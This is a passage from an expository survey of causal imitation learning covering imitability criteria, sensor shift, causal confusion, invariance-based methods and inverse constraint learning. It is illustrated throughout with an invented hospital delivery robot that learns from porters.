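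Liao and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing a policy from observational data. They give conditions under which one source supplies the outcome for each action and situation while another supplies how often a relevant side variable takes each value, much as Hospitals A and C do here. When the records omit something that influenced both the demonstrator's action and the outcome, their method needs extra variables to compensate, such as an instrument, which affects the outcome only by shifting the action.

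## Copying a demonstrator who sees what the learner does not

A designer needs data on outcomes, and sometimes an experiment, to work out what slowing achieves. Without either, the designer could treat the norm as a habit and copy the porters, hoping the robot gets the same results. This can fail because porters react to things the robot cannot detect, so the robot may match the porters' behavior throughout its records and still do much worse than they do.

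### A hidden coin

Bareinboim and colleagues reduce the problem to a fair coin that decides which of two actions is right. The demonstrator sees the coin and always takes the right action. The records contain only the actions, split evenly between the two. A learner that reproduces these frequencies without seeing the coin is right half the time, as it would be under any other rule that doesn't depend on the coin.

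The invented delivery robot faces a milder version of this problem. With Hospital A's new trolleys, porters slow for 90% of frail patients and 30% of sturdy ones, or 60% overall, and 1.8% of their passes end in a near-collision. A robot that slows for a random 60% of patients loses as much time as the porters do, but it has more near-collisions because it slows too rarely for frail patients and too often for sturdy ones. Its near-collision rate is 1% when it slows and 6% when it doesn't, which gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3% overall.

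### The imitation backdoor criterion

Demonstrations often leave out the outcome that matters, such as how well a driver drove. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show that such records cannot determine how well any given policy would do. They ask instead whether a learner can match the demonstrator's results without knowing what those results are. An outcome is imitable if the records determine a policy π for which

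P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the causal diagram. Here do(π) means replacing the demonstrator's decision equation with π, and P(y) is the distribution of outcomes that the demonstrator achieved.

The imitation backdoor criterion tests for this. It requires a set Z of variables that the learner can observe before acting and that the action does not affect. Z must also block every path between the action X and the outcome Y that remains when the arrows leaving X are deleted. If such a set exists, the learner should copy the demonstrator's frequencies given Z, so that π(x | z) = P(x | z). Once Z is known, anything else the demonstrator was reacting to has no bearing on the outcome, so the learner can replace it with chance. If no such set exists, then in at least one model that fits the diagram, every policy the learner could derive fails. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023),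 in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, show that it is enough to test the set of all variables available to the learner that directly or indirectly affect the action or the outcome.

The robot can observe whether a patient is nearby (N) and whether the floor has a marking (M). With the arrow X → Y deleted, conditioning on N blocks the path X ← N → Y. The diagram still fails the test because nothing the robot can observe blocks the path through frailty (F), X ← F → Y.

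Passing the test for one outcome doesn't imply passing it for others. Suppose frail and sturdy patients have the same risk of a near-collision, and porters slow for frail patients only out of courtesy. The arrow F → Y disappears, N blocks all the remaining paths, and the diagram passes the test for near-collisions. A robot that slows for a random 60% of patients would then have the porters' near-collision rate, but it would slow for some sturdy patients and fail to slow for some frail ones.

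Copying can also be safe in some conditions but not others. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of a driver who follows a speed limit that the learner cannot see. In heavy traffic the limit does not affect the driver's speed, so the learner loses nothing by not knowing it. Using such facts makes it much harder to compute whether copying is safe. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, whereas the ordinary test, which ignores such facts, is quick.

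### The driving experiment

Giving the learner every available input may not be the safest choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a synthetic driving task based on drone recordings of highway traffic. The learner had to choose a car's speed, and could observe the speed of the car in front and whether the car on the left was braking. It could not observe the front car's tail light, which influenced both the demonstrator and the car on the left. The weather, also unrecorded, influenced the left car's braking and the demonstrator's reward.

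The left car's braking is therefore a collider between the tail light and the weather. Using it as an input opens a path from the demonstrator's action to the reward, so the front car's speed meets the criterion alone but not together with the braking. Zhang and colleagues trained one imitator on each set of inputs. The total absolute difference between the imitator's reward distribution and the demonstrator's was 0.0018 when the imitator used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 when it used both inputs. The diagram was right by construction, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test whether people can draw the right diagram for a real road.

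### Matching results by changing the habit

A diagram that fails the criterion may still allow imitation once the actual numbers in the data come in. The robot's case fails, but Hospital A recorded near-collisions and ran a coin-toss experiment, so the designer knows that the rate is 1% at slow speed and 6% at normal speed. If the robot slows for a share q of patients, it matches the porters' record when

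q × 1% + (1 − q) × 6% = 1.8%,

which gives q = 84%. To be as safe as the porters, a robot that cannot recognize frailty has to slow for 84% of patients, where the porters slow for 60%. It matches their safety and gives up some of their speed.

Zhang and colleagues automate this kind of calculation for cases without an experiment or a recorded reward. Their algorithm looks for a surrogate, an observed variable through which the policy has all its effect on the reward. If the records are enough to determine how the policy affects the surrogate, the algorithm finds a policy that reproduces the surrogate's distribution. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the difference in rewards was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for plain copying.

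### Several actions in a row

A delivery takes many decisions that interact. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, construct a case with two hidden coins, each 0 or 1. The demonstrator's first action copies the first coin. A visible signal then shows whether the two coins differ, and the second action copies the signal. Success requires an even number of ones among the two actions and the second coin, which the demonstrator always achieves. A learner that cannot see the first coin has to guess the first action, and it succeeds half the time whatever it does next. The causal diagram for this case still passes the standard test for whether records identify the effect of a series of actions, so imitation needs a separate test.

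Kumor and colleagues propose a test that works backward from the last action. For each action, the analyst redraws the diagram with all later actions under the learner's policy. The action passes if its inputs block every path to the outcome, as before, or if it no longer affects the outcome. A later action can therefore repair an earlier mistake.

Suppose a call bell, which the robot cannot hear, tends to bring a patient into the corridor. Porters who hear it slow their trolleys at the entrance and keep that speed. The robot can only choose its entrance speed at random, going slowly as often as porters do overall. If it then keeps that speed, it will often pass patients too fast. It should instead choose again once it can see the corridor, going slowly as often as porters do when a patient is there. If near-collisions depend only on whether a patient is present and how fast the trolley passes,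 the robot's near-collision rate will then match the porters', whatever its entrance speed. That match would not be guaranteed if the patient came into view only after the second choice.

Kumor and colleagues prove that this criterion is both necessary and sufficient, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding the inputs. They also simulated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where a later action repairs an earlier one, the average gap between demonstrator and learner was 0.04% with the inputs selected by the criterion, 0.26% with all observed variables, and 0.27% with only the observed variables the demonstrator had used. All three gaps are small. When the criterion fails, the learner cannot match the demonstrator in at least one model, as in the hidden coin example, but the gap in a typical model may be small. A designer who knows only the diagram cannot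 tell which kind of model applies.

### Long tasks

Choosing good inputs does not stop small errors from accumulating. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested this with simulated robots that had to cross mazes in a hidden wind. The demonstrator knew which way its body was facing, while the learner had only a compass. The criterion excludes the compass because both the wind and the robot's orientation affect its reading, which makes it a collider. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal. Copying with the selected inputs reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71.2% in one that took about 700, and 30.8% when a humanoid robot needed more than 1,000.

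Tagor and colleagues' two new methods averaged about 90% success, but they require the learner to practice in the environment, which is hard to allow with patients. They also select inputs from a fixed window of recent steps, because applying the full criterion to a thousand steps is impractical. The shortcut is correct if influences last for a limited time and the mechanisms stay the same throughout the task. Strictly speaking, the maze is not imitable, because the learner never sees the robot's orientation, so these success rates are not guaranteed.

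Some disturbances are hidden from both the learner and the demonstrator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates this noise from the variables that only the demonstrator sees. It removes the noise's influence by using the earlier history of the task as an instrumental variable.

### When the sensors change

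The imitation criterion concerns a learner that takes the demonstrator's place in the same environment. Moving to Hospital B adds a condition, even if porters slow for frail patients only out of courtesy. A robot trained in Hospital A slows for 60% of patients, but porters following the same rule in Hospital B, where a tenth of patients are frail, would slow for 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. The selection node on frailty still has an open path to the porters' action, and the robot's inputs must block that path too for the habit to carry over.

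Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, consider cases where the demonstrator, the recording equipment and the learner sense different things. In their example, a car signals that it will pull out, and the driver behind brakes to let it in. Drone footage does not show the signal, so in the records the car ahead pulls out only when the driver behind brakes. A learner that thought the braking made the other car pull out would conclude that it could accelerate at any time and the other car would stay in its lane.

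Their main assumption is that outcomes respond to the true state and the action in the same way in both environments. With frailty f as the true state, this means

P*(y | x, f) = P(y | x, f).

The selection diagram for the two hospitals made the same assumption by leaving near-collisions without a selection node. Etesami and Geiger also assume that the designer knows how each sensor responds to each state, for instance from calibration. If w is the recorded reading, and it depends only on the true state, then

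P(y, x, w) = Σ_f P(w | f) P(y, x, f).

The records give the left side of the equation and the calibration gives P(w | f), which leaves a set of linear equations in the unknown P(y, x, f).

Suppose a camera takes over from the nurse in Hospital A. It flags 80% of frail patients and, by mistake, 20% of sturdy ones. Porters slowed for 1,200 patients, of whom the camera flagged 780. If a of the 1,200 were frail and b were sturdy, then

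0.8a + 0.2b = 780 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 420,

so a = 900 and b = 300, as in the nurse's notes. The same calculation for the other passes and for the near-collisions gives all the rates that the notes gave, apart from sampling error.

An exact answer requires a sensor whose readings depend on the state. If the camera flagged half of the frail patients and half of the sturdy ones, both equations would reduce to a + b = 1,200, and any split of the 1,200 between a and b would fit. Etesami and Geiger give an algorithm that finds every solution in such cases.

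If the robot in Hospital B can sense what the porters sensed, its best policy is the porters' own rule, and equations of the same kind recover it. Etesami and Geiger also offer an easier approximation that averages the recorded frequencies. Porters slow for 78% of flagged patients and 42% of unflagged ones, so for frail patients the approximation gives 0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 42% = 70.8%, well below the true 90%. However, in a test of how drivers respond to the car ahead, which used real trajectories with artificial sensor noise, the exact method for linear relationships gave more variable estimates than averaging and was more accurate only with enough data.

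### When the sensor's errors are unknown

Designers often don't know a sensor's error rates, and may train the robot to copy the porters using the camera's flag as input. The learned policy then depends on the camera. In Hospital A, 80% of flagged patients are frail, so porters slow for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of them. Suppose another hospital has the same patients and porters, but a camera that is right only 60% of the time. Porters there follow the same rule but slow for only 66% of flagged patients, because a flag is weaker evidence of frailty.

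Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, propose a target that does not have this dependence. They ask what the demonstrator would most often do if something set the visible state to v and left the hidden state alone:

P(x | do(v)) = Σ_f P(x | v, f) P(f).

A learner that copies actions given only the visible state v averages the demonstrator's rule over the hidden states f, weighting each by P(f | v). If the learner also uses the flag w, the weights become P(f | v, w), which by Bayes' rule depend on P(w | f), the probability that the measuring process produces w when the hidden state is f. The proposed target weights each hidden state only by its overall frequency, P(f).

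Suppose half of all patients in Hospital A are frail, but only a fifth of those in crowded corridors are, because frail patients avoid crowds. Porters then slow for 42% of patients in crowded corridors, so a robot that copies their more common action keeps its speed there. Under do(crowded), the figure is 60%, so a robot that uses this figure slows. If frail patients in another hospital do not avoid crowds, the correct figure there is still 60% rather than 42%. In Hospital A, however, a robot that slows in crowded corridors agrees with the porters less often than one that keeps its speed.

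The target can still change with the share of frail patients. Slowing is the more common action only if more than a third of patients are frail. In Hospital B only a tenth are, so the target there would be never to slow. The target is also based on the demonstrators' actions, not their outcomes, so even a learner that estimates it perfectly may not match the demonstrators' safety record.

Bo and Ghassami compared their method with both kinds of copying in simulations, training on 100 to 1,000 decisions and testing on 1,000. Copying from the visible state alone became noticeably worse when they changed how the hidden state related to the visible one, and copying from the noisy measurement became clearly worse when they changed the measuring process. Their method's error stayed nearly constant in both cases.

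They found a similar pattern with real vital signs from intensive care patients, blood lactate as the hidden state, and simulated clinicians and measurements. They changed the measurements drastically by reversing the relation between the readings and lactate. In another test, they kept only patients with very high lactate and at least 12 hours in intensive care. Their method also stayed stable in that test, although the theory does not guarantee this when the hidden state's distribution changes. Because the clinicians were simulated to follow the assumed rule, neither study shows how often real demonstrators follow it.

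To recover the target from demonstrations, Bo and Ghassami need two separate sources of information about the hidden state. They use the noisy measurement w and the previous visible state v′. Given the hidden state, the measurement must be independent of both visible states, and the previous visible state must affect the action only through the current one. Two equations then hold:

- P(x | v′, v) = Σ_f P(x | v, f) P(f | v′, v)
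- P(w | v′, v) = Σ_f P(w | f) P(f | v′, v)

Both contain the same unknown weights P(f | v′, v), so the weights cancel when the equations are combined. Written as matrices for a fixed v, the result is

P(x | do(v)) = P(x | v′, v) · P(w | v′, v)⁻¹ · P(w),

where a designer can estimate every term from the records without knowing the sensor's error rates. The inverse exists only if both sources distinguish all the hidden states, after merging any surplus categories. For continuous variables, a more demanding condition of the same kind takes its place.

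The method also needs a form of overlap, in which every visible state occurs alongside every hidden state. Finally, the hidden state must account for everything that influences both the visible state and the demonstrator's action. This raises the separate problem of whether any data can rule out further hidden causes.

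## Using several environments to find what the demonstrator responds to

A robot copies the porters badly if it cannot see what they see, but it can also do so because it sees more than they use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving very well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. A network of the same design drives well if the dashboard is masked out of its images.

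Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them. A learner with this problem typically performs worse when given more input. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. Every policy had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had lower held-out error than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. In an earlier driving experiment that they cite, a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions.

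### The robot that follows the paint

The delivery robot can make this mistake with floor markings. To simplify the arithmetic, the invented example now leaves out frailty and uses new numbers. In Hospital A, a patient is nearby on 40% of passes. Yellow markings appear on 90% of those passes and on 10% of the rest. Porters slow on 95% of passes with a patient nearby and on 5% of the others, whether or not there are markings. Porters in Hospital B would do the same, but there the markings appear on 20% of passes with a patient nearby and on 60% of the rest.

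Of 1,000 passes in Hospital A, 420 are on marked floor, 360 of them with a patient nearby. Porters slow on 0.95 × 360 + 0.05 × 60 = 345 of these passes, or 82%. On the 580 unmarked passes they slow 65 times, or 11%. A robot that has learned these two frequencies will slow in Hospital B for

0.2 × 82% + 0.8 × 11% = 25%

of patients, where porters would slow for 95%. It will also slow on 54% of the passes with nobody nearby.

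Training can easily lead to this result. In Hospital A, the rule "slow on marked floor" matches the porters' behavior on 86% of passes, and the rule "slow near patients" matches it on 95%. But suppose the robot's sensors are right about whether a patient is nearby only 80% of the time. The patient rule then matches on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77% of passes, so an algorithm that minimizes error will select the marked-floor rule.

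De Haan and colleagues remove the confusion by intervening. They train one network to act on any subset of its inputs by hiding inputs at random. To find the right subset, they either ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or run the candidate policies and compare their rewards. In a hospital, this would mean interviewing porters about many situations or trying out bad policies near patients. Records from a second hospital may make both the interviews and the trials unnecessary.

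### Invariant causal prediction

If someone knows all the direct causes of a porter's action, the probability of the action given those causes stays the same when other things change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this property to search for the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every set of recorded variables, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of the action given that set is the same in all environments.
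2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the variables that belong to every remaining set.

Let S* be the true set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that the method returns. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

S* is invariant, so it passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection can contain only variables in S*. The guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so testing more sets does not weaken it. At α = 5%, the method has at most a 5% chance of naming any variable that porters ignore.

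The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- Porters respond to the causes in the same way in every environment. On a selection diagram, no selection node points at their action.
- Whatever else affects the action is independent of its recorded causes and has the same distribution everywhere.
- The division of the records into environments does not depend on the action or on anything the action affects.

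The method doesn't require knowing which variables changed between the environments, or how, but its assumptions exclude some familiar cases. If porters respond to frailty and nobody records it, a hospital with fewer frail patients will show a lower rate of slowing near patients, and the set containing only "patient nearby" will fail the test. The method also can't establish what porters respond to in a hospital outside the data, because the porters in A and C may agree but differ from those in B.

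### Two versions of Hospital C

Suppose the designer adds records from Hospital C, which has porters like those in A. In one version of C, only the markings differ from A: they appear on half of all passes, whether or not a patient is nearby. In the other version, the planners painted markings as they did in A, but a patient is nearby on 70% of passes. The table shows how often porters slow, given each candidate set.

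| Candidate set | Hospital A | C with different markings | C with more patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 41% | 41% | 68% |
| Marking | 82% marked, 11% unmarked | 41% marked, 41% unmarked | 91% marked, 24% unmarked |
| Patient nearby | 95% near, 5% otherwise | 95% near, 5% otherwise | 95% near, 5% otherwise |
| Both | 95% near, 5% otherwise, on any floor | same as A | same as A |

With different markings, the method rejects only the set containing the marking alone. It keeps the empty set because porters slow on 41% of passes in both hospitals. The method returns only variables that appear in every set it keeps, so here it returns nothing. With more patients, it rejects the empty set too. The remaining sets are "patient nearby" and "both", so it returns "patient nearby", the variable they share.

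Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, prove the general rules behind these outcomes, assuming that separate influences do not happen to cancel. The empty set passes exactly when none of the things that changed affects the action, directly or indirectly. Every set that passes includes any direct cause that itself changed. A designer who can choose the next hospital to record should therefore look for one with more or fewer patients in the corridors rather than one with different paint.

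Even from the empty result, the designer learns that the markings do not cause slowing, directly or indirectly, because the markings changed and the overall rate of slowing did not. If the designer also assumes that porters respond to at least one recorded variable, the empty set is ruled out, and intersecting the other two surviving sets gives "patient nearby", with the same guarantee as before.

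Peters and colleagues also give conditions under which the method finds every cause. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, it does so if, for each variable other than the action, some environment disturbs that variable alone. Two environments can also be enough if one disturbs none of those variables and the other disturbs all of them at once. With one environment, the data identify no causes. Adding environments can enlarge the set of identified causes but never shrink it.

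A designer with records from only one hospital can sometimes divide them into several environments. The division might be between visiting hours and the rest of the day, since a porter's speed does not affect the time of day. Dividing the records by whether a near-collision followed would break the guarantee, because slowing down affects whether one happens.

If the porters in C respond differently from those in A, the method may reject every set. Peters and colleagues return the empty set in that case, while *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) returns all the variables, following the mathematical convention for an intersection of no sets. The designer should act on neither answer, because when every set fails, either an assumption is false or the test has made one of its rare errors.

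### From a list of causes to a policy

The method guards against false causes but can miss true ones, and a policy needs all the causes that matter. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives examples in which the set of variables the method returns is not invariant. If porters slow down for both patients and wet floors but the method finds only the patients, how often they slow when a patient is present will still vary with how often the floors are wet. A robot that uses only the returned variables may then fail in a new environment, even though every one of those variables is a real cause.

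The search also takes a lot of computation. With 20 recorded variables there are about a million sets to test, and each further variable doubles the number. Peters and colleagues suggest stopping early when the answer is already empty, or first discarding variables that do not help to predict the action. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether any informative invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relationships and unlimited data. A fast method for every case would therefore also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Settling for reasonably accurate predictions instead of the exact set does not remove the difficulty.

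These are worst-case results, and special cases can be manageable. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) replaces the list of separate tests with an optimization problem. A variable counts as a likely cause if excluding it leaves no invariant set.

Gu and colleagues point out another drawback. Suppose cows appear on grass and camels on sand in 95% of the images from one source and in 70% from another. An invariant classifier ignores the background because the background's reliability varies between sources. This is the best choice if the next source reverses the pattern, but it reduces accuracy wherever the background is right more than half the time. Gu and colleagues therefore penalize a variable more when predictions that use it vary more across environments, and let the analyst set the strength of the penalty. With no penalty,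 the method selects the model that best predicts the pooled data, but with a strong penalty and under further conditions, it selects the causal model.

### Invariant risk minimization

All of this assumes a list of named variables, but a robot's camera supplies thousands of pixels. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the variables together with the predictor. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, write the problem as

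minimize Σ_e L_e(w∘φ) over φ and w, where w also minimizes L_e(w∘φ) in each environment e separately.

Here φ turns the input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and L_e is the prediction error in environment e. The features are acceptable only if the same w is the best predictor for them in every environment. Floor markings fail this test because the best prediction on marked floor is 82% in Hospital A and 41% in the version of C with different markings, while patient presence passes. Invariant risk minimization looks for the most predictive features that pass, whereas invariant causal prediction keeps only the features shared by every set that passes. Invariant risk minimization can therefore find "patient nearby" in the case where invariant causal prediction returns nothing.

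Invariant risk minimization, however, lacks invariant causal prediction's protection against false causes. Suppose every trolley had a brake light visible in the camera image. A lit brake light would mean that the porter was slowing in every hospital, so it would be both invariant and perfectly predictive. Invariant risk minimization would select the light and reproduce the original driving mistake. Only an environment that disturbed the light, such as a hospital with broken bulbs, would expose the mistake. Invariant causal prediction would return nothing here, because "brake light" and "patient nearby" would each pass its test, and it returns only the variables that all passing sets share.

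The problem as stated is hard to solve, so developers use a simpler version called IRMv1. It lets φ produce the prediction directly, multiplies it by a number w, and adds a penalty:

minimize Σ_e [L_e(φ) + λ‖∇_w L_e(w·φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e. With squared error, a paint-based predictor fitted to Hospital A has no penalty there but a penalty of about 0.09 in Hospital C, where the markings differ. The patient-based predictor has no penalty in either hospital. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

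Scaling is a weak check because each hospital supplies only one equation. If floor paint came in five colors, a paint-based predictor would have five values to choose, and with two hospitals, many choices would satisfy both equations while still following the paint.

Experiments have also given mixed results. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, tested the penalty on intensive care records, where the learner predicted when clinicians put patients on a ventilator. They added an artificial variable that matched the clinician's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in another and 0.8 in the test environment. Plain copying agreed with the clinicians 78.3% of the time in the test environment, and adding the penalty raised this to 79.1%. For three other imitation methods, the penalty lowered agreement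 by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points. In four simulated control tasks, it generally brought no improvement and made training less stable.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) reports more success with a different kind of imitation, which trains a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's. The penalty was applied to the classifier. On a simulated four-legged robot, it raised one such method's score from 2,163 to 4,291. In a simple navigation task with eight settings, the best of four penalty strengths beat training without a penalty in seven. No single strength did so in all eight, and many of the differences were smaller than the reported spread. A designer who cannot measure performance in the target environment has no obvious way to choose the strength.

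### Invariant causal imitation learning

Bica and colleagues tried the penalty mainly for comparison with a method of their own, invariant causal imitation learning. It divides each observation into a part s that the demonstrator responds to and a part η that merely accompanies it. Two structural assumptions make the division possible:

- All environments share s. The demonstrator's action depends only on s, and the distribution of s, the action given s and the dynamics of s are the same everywhere.
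- The training environments differ through interventions on the observations, and none of these interventions affects a cause of the action.

The action must also have no hidden causes. Under these assumptions, the method trains s so that a classifier should be unable to tell from it which environment an observation came from. In addition, s should carry no information about η, and s, η and the action together should predict the next observation. The policy uses only s. A further training term discourages actions that would lead to situations unlike those in the demonstrations, which limits the accumulation of small errors.

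On the ventilator task, the method agreed with the clinicians 85.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the best alternative. It also did better than the alternatives in the control tasks. These tests favor the method because Bica and colleagues created the environments by adding or altering irrelevant features, as its assumptions require, whereas real hospitals usually also differ in things that clinicians respond to.

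Invariant imitation assumes the opposite kind of variety from the kind invariant causal prediction needs. The version of Hospital C with different markings suits invariant imitation perfectly, because the hospital a pass came from can be identified from the markings but not from whether a patient is present. Training would discard the markings and keep patient presence, whereas invariant causal prediction returns nothing from the same records.

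The version with more patients has the reverse effect. If the two hospitals supply equal numbers of records, a pass with a patient nearby comes from C with probability 0.7 / (0.4 + 0.7) = 64%. Patient presence now helps the classifier identify the hospital, so training tends to remove it from s, even though porters respond to it. A designer therefore has to know roughly how two hospitals differ before choosing between the methods. If both the markings and the number of patients differ, invariant causal prediction can still return "patient nearby", but the assumptions of invariant imitation fail.

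### Invariant rewards

Copying actions carries over a habit. Ovinnikov and colleagues apply invariance to the reward instead, which is closer to the porters' reasons. They treat each demonstrator, or group of demonstrators, as an environment. One porter may prefer the left side of the corridor and another may take longer routes to avoid lifts, but all of them want to deliver the load without hitting anyone. The method assumes that the demonstrators share at least part of one underlying reward and that their differences are interventions on how they pursue it. (Using differences in dynamics to identify a reward is a separate problem.)

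In small problems, the penalty for each demonstrator is the squared distance between the average features of that person's demonstrations and the average features that the learned reward predicts. Ordinary reward learning pools all the demonstrations, so the route with the most recordings dominates. In a grid where three groups of demonstrators took different paths to the same corner, the ordinary method learned a reward that overfitted the recorded paths. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected the different paths.

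Ovinnikov and colleagues then tested the method on five simulated walking and running robots. They learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, changed the robot's body mass, and trained a policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table gives the policies' scores on the true reward for one of the three learning algorithms they tried. The smoothness penalty is a standard alternative that is not based on causes.

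| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across all three algorithms, the invariance penalty beat no penalty in all 15 comparisons and beat the smoothness penalty in 14. Several of the gains over the smoothness penalty are small, so part of the benefit may come from preventing overfitting in general. The demonstrators also differed much less than real people do, because they were all the same trained policy with random noise disturbing its actions.

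Choosing the penalty strength is a more serious problem for practical use. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose it separately for each robot, and they call the lack of an automatic way to tune it the method's main limitation. In simulation, they could compare strengths using the true reward. For Hospital B, the designer can't make this comparison because the true reward is what the designer is trying to learn.

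### Robots and misleading cues

Recent work on robot arms mostly uses other evidence to find what the demonstrator responds to. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* adapts the approach of de Haan and colleagues to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one gripper to the other. All the demonstrations include six irrelevant cubes in fixed positions. An ordinary policy completed the task in 89% of attempts with those cubes present and in 23% without them. Even without them, it touched the right cube in 87% of attempts, so most of its failures came later in the task. The researchers then trained a policy with randomly hidden image features, ran it with different features hidden, and kept the selection that earned the most reward. This policy succeeded in 96% of attempts with the irrelevant cubes and 82% without them. A random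 selection of features succeeded in only 48% without them, so choosing the features by reward helped.

The developers also varied the number, position and color of the irrelevant cubes in the demonstrations. Success rates ranged from 34% to 91%, depending on how often the demonstrations contained only a few cubes and so resembled the test. Simply varying the demonstrations can therefore work better than the causal method, but only if the designers guess correctly how the target environment will differ from the demonstrations.

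Choosing among existing demonstrations can also break a misleading association. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) traces a robot's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them, so that developers can remove harmful ones or add helpful ones. This technique helped the robot misled by a white background, but it needs trial runs in which the misleading cue causes failures.

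*GABRIL* (2025) uses a signal that is easier to collect, the demonstrator's gaze, to direct a policy toward the parts of an image that people looked at. Porters wearing eye trackers would presumably look at patients more than at paint. Gaze is indirect evidence, though, because people can look at something without acting on it and can notice things at the edge of their vision. A cue may also matter only at certain moments. *What Matters, When?* (2026) examines which visual cues mislead a robot, which object it then gets wrong, and when the mistake begins to affect its behavior.

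Sometimes the best remedy is to add an input. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) describes a robot that learned to pull objects out of tightly packed clutter. The demonstrators reacted to contact forces, and policies that could sense force were gentler than one that could not. The developers suspect that the policy without force sensing relied on irrelevant cues because its input lacked the real cause. The delivery robot has the same problem when its sensors are right about patients only 80% of the time. With accurate sensors, ordinary training would no longer favor relying on the paint.

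## Recovering a constraint when the dynamics change

A robot that has learned to ignore floor paint may copy the porters accurately and still hit a patient in Hospital B, because it takes longer to stop on the polished floors there. Its designer may prefer to learn the constraint behind the porters' actions and let the robot work out how to respect it. Inverse constraint learning methods do this by looking for behavior that would have earned a high reward but that the demonstrator did not choose, and inferring that a constraint forbids it.

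The learner needs a reward to know which behavior would have scored well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as given. For the porters, the given reward could be the loss of one point for each minute of travel.

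### Choosing the constraint that best explains the records

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model demonstrators as choosing well most of the time. The probability that a demonstrator takes a path is proportional to e^R, where R is the path's total reward. A constraint makes some paths impossible and divides their probability among the rest. The most likely constraint removes the most probability without removing any path that a demonstrator took.

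In another invented case, a porter can reach a ward through the patients' day room in one minute, along the corridor in two, or around the garden in four. The model assigns these routes probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. But in every record, the porter takes the corridor. Forbidding the garden would raise the corridor's probability only to 27%, while forbidding the day room would raise it to 88%, so the method infers that the day room is forbidden. One record of a porter crossing the day room would rule out this constraint, because every demonstration has to respect it.

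The algorithm adds constraints one at a time, and it can add too many. Forbidding the garden as well would raise the corridor's probability from 88% to 100%, although porters avoid the garden only because it is slow.

### A game with several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn the search into a game that works with neural networks. One player picks a constraint c, a function that assigns a cost to states and actions. The other picks a policy π_k for each task k, which has to earn as much of that task's reward as it can without incurring the cost. The constraint player then looks for the c that maximizes

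Σ_k [J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^D, c)],

where π_k^D is the demonstrator's policy and J(π, c) is the expected total cost of following π. This penalizes whatever the learner does and the demonstrator doesn't. The players take turns until the learner's policies are about as safe as the demonstrator's and earn at least as much.

When the game uses only one task, the learned constraint tends to forbid too much. Learners usually get a bonus for varying their actions (an entropy bonus), so they sometimes visit every state they can reach. The constraint player does best by forbidding every state that the demonstrator never visited, whether dangerous or just out of the way. If all the records show deliveries from the pharmacy to one ward, the learned constraint may forbid the corridors to every other ward.

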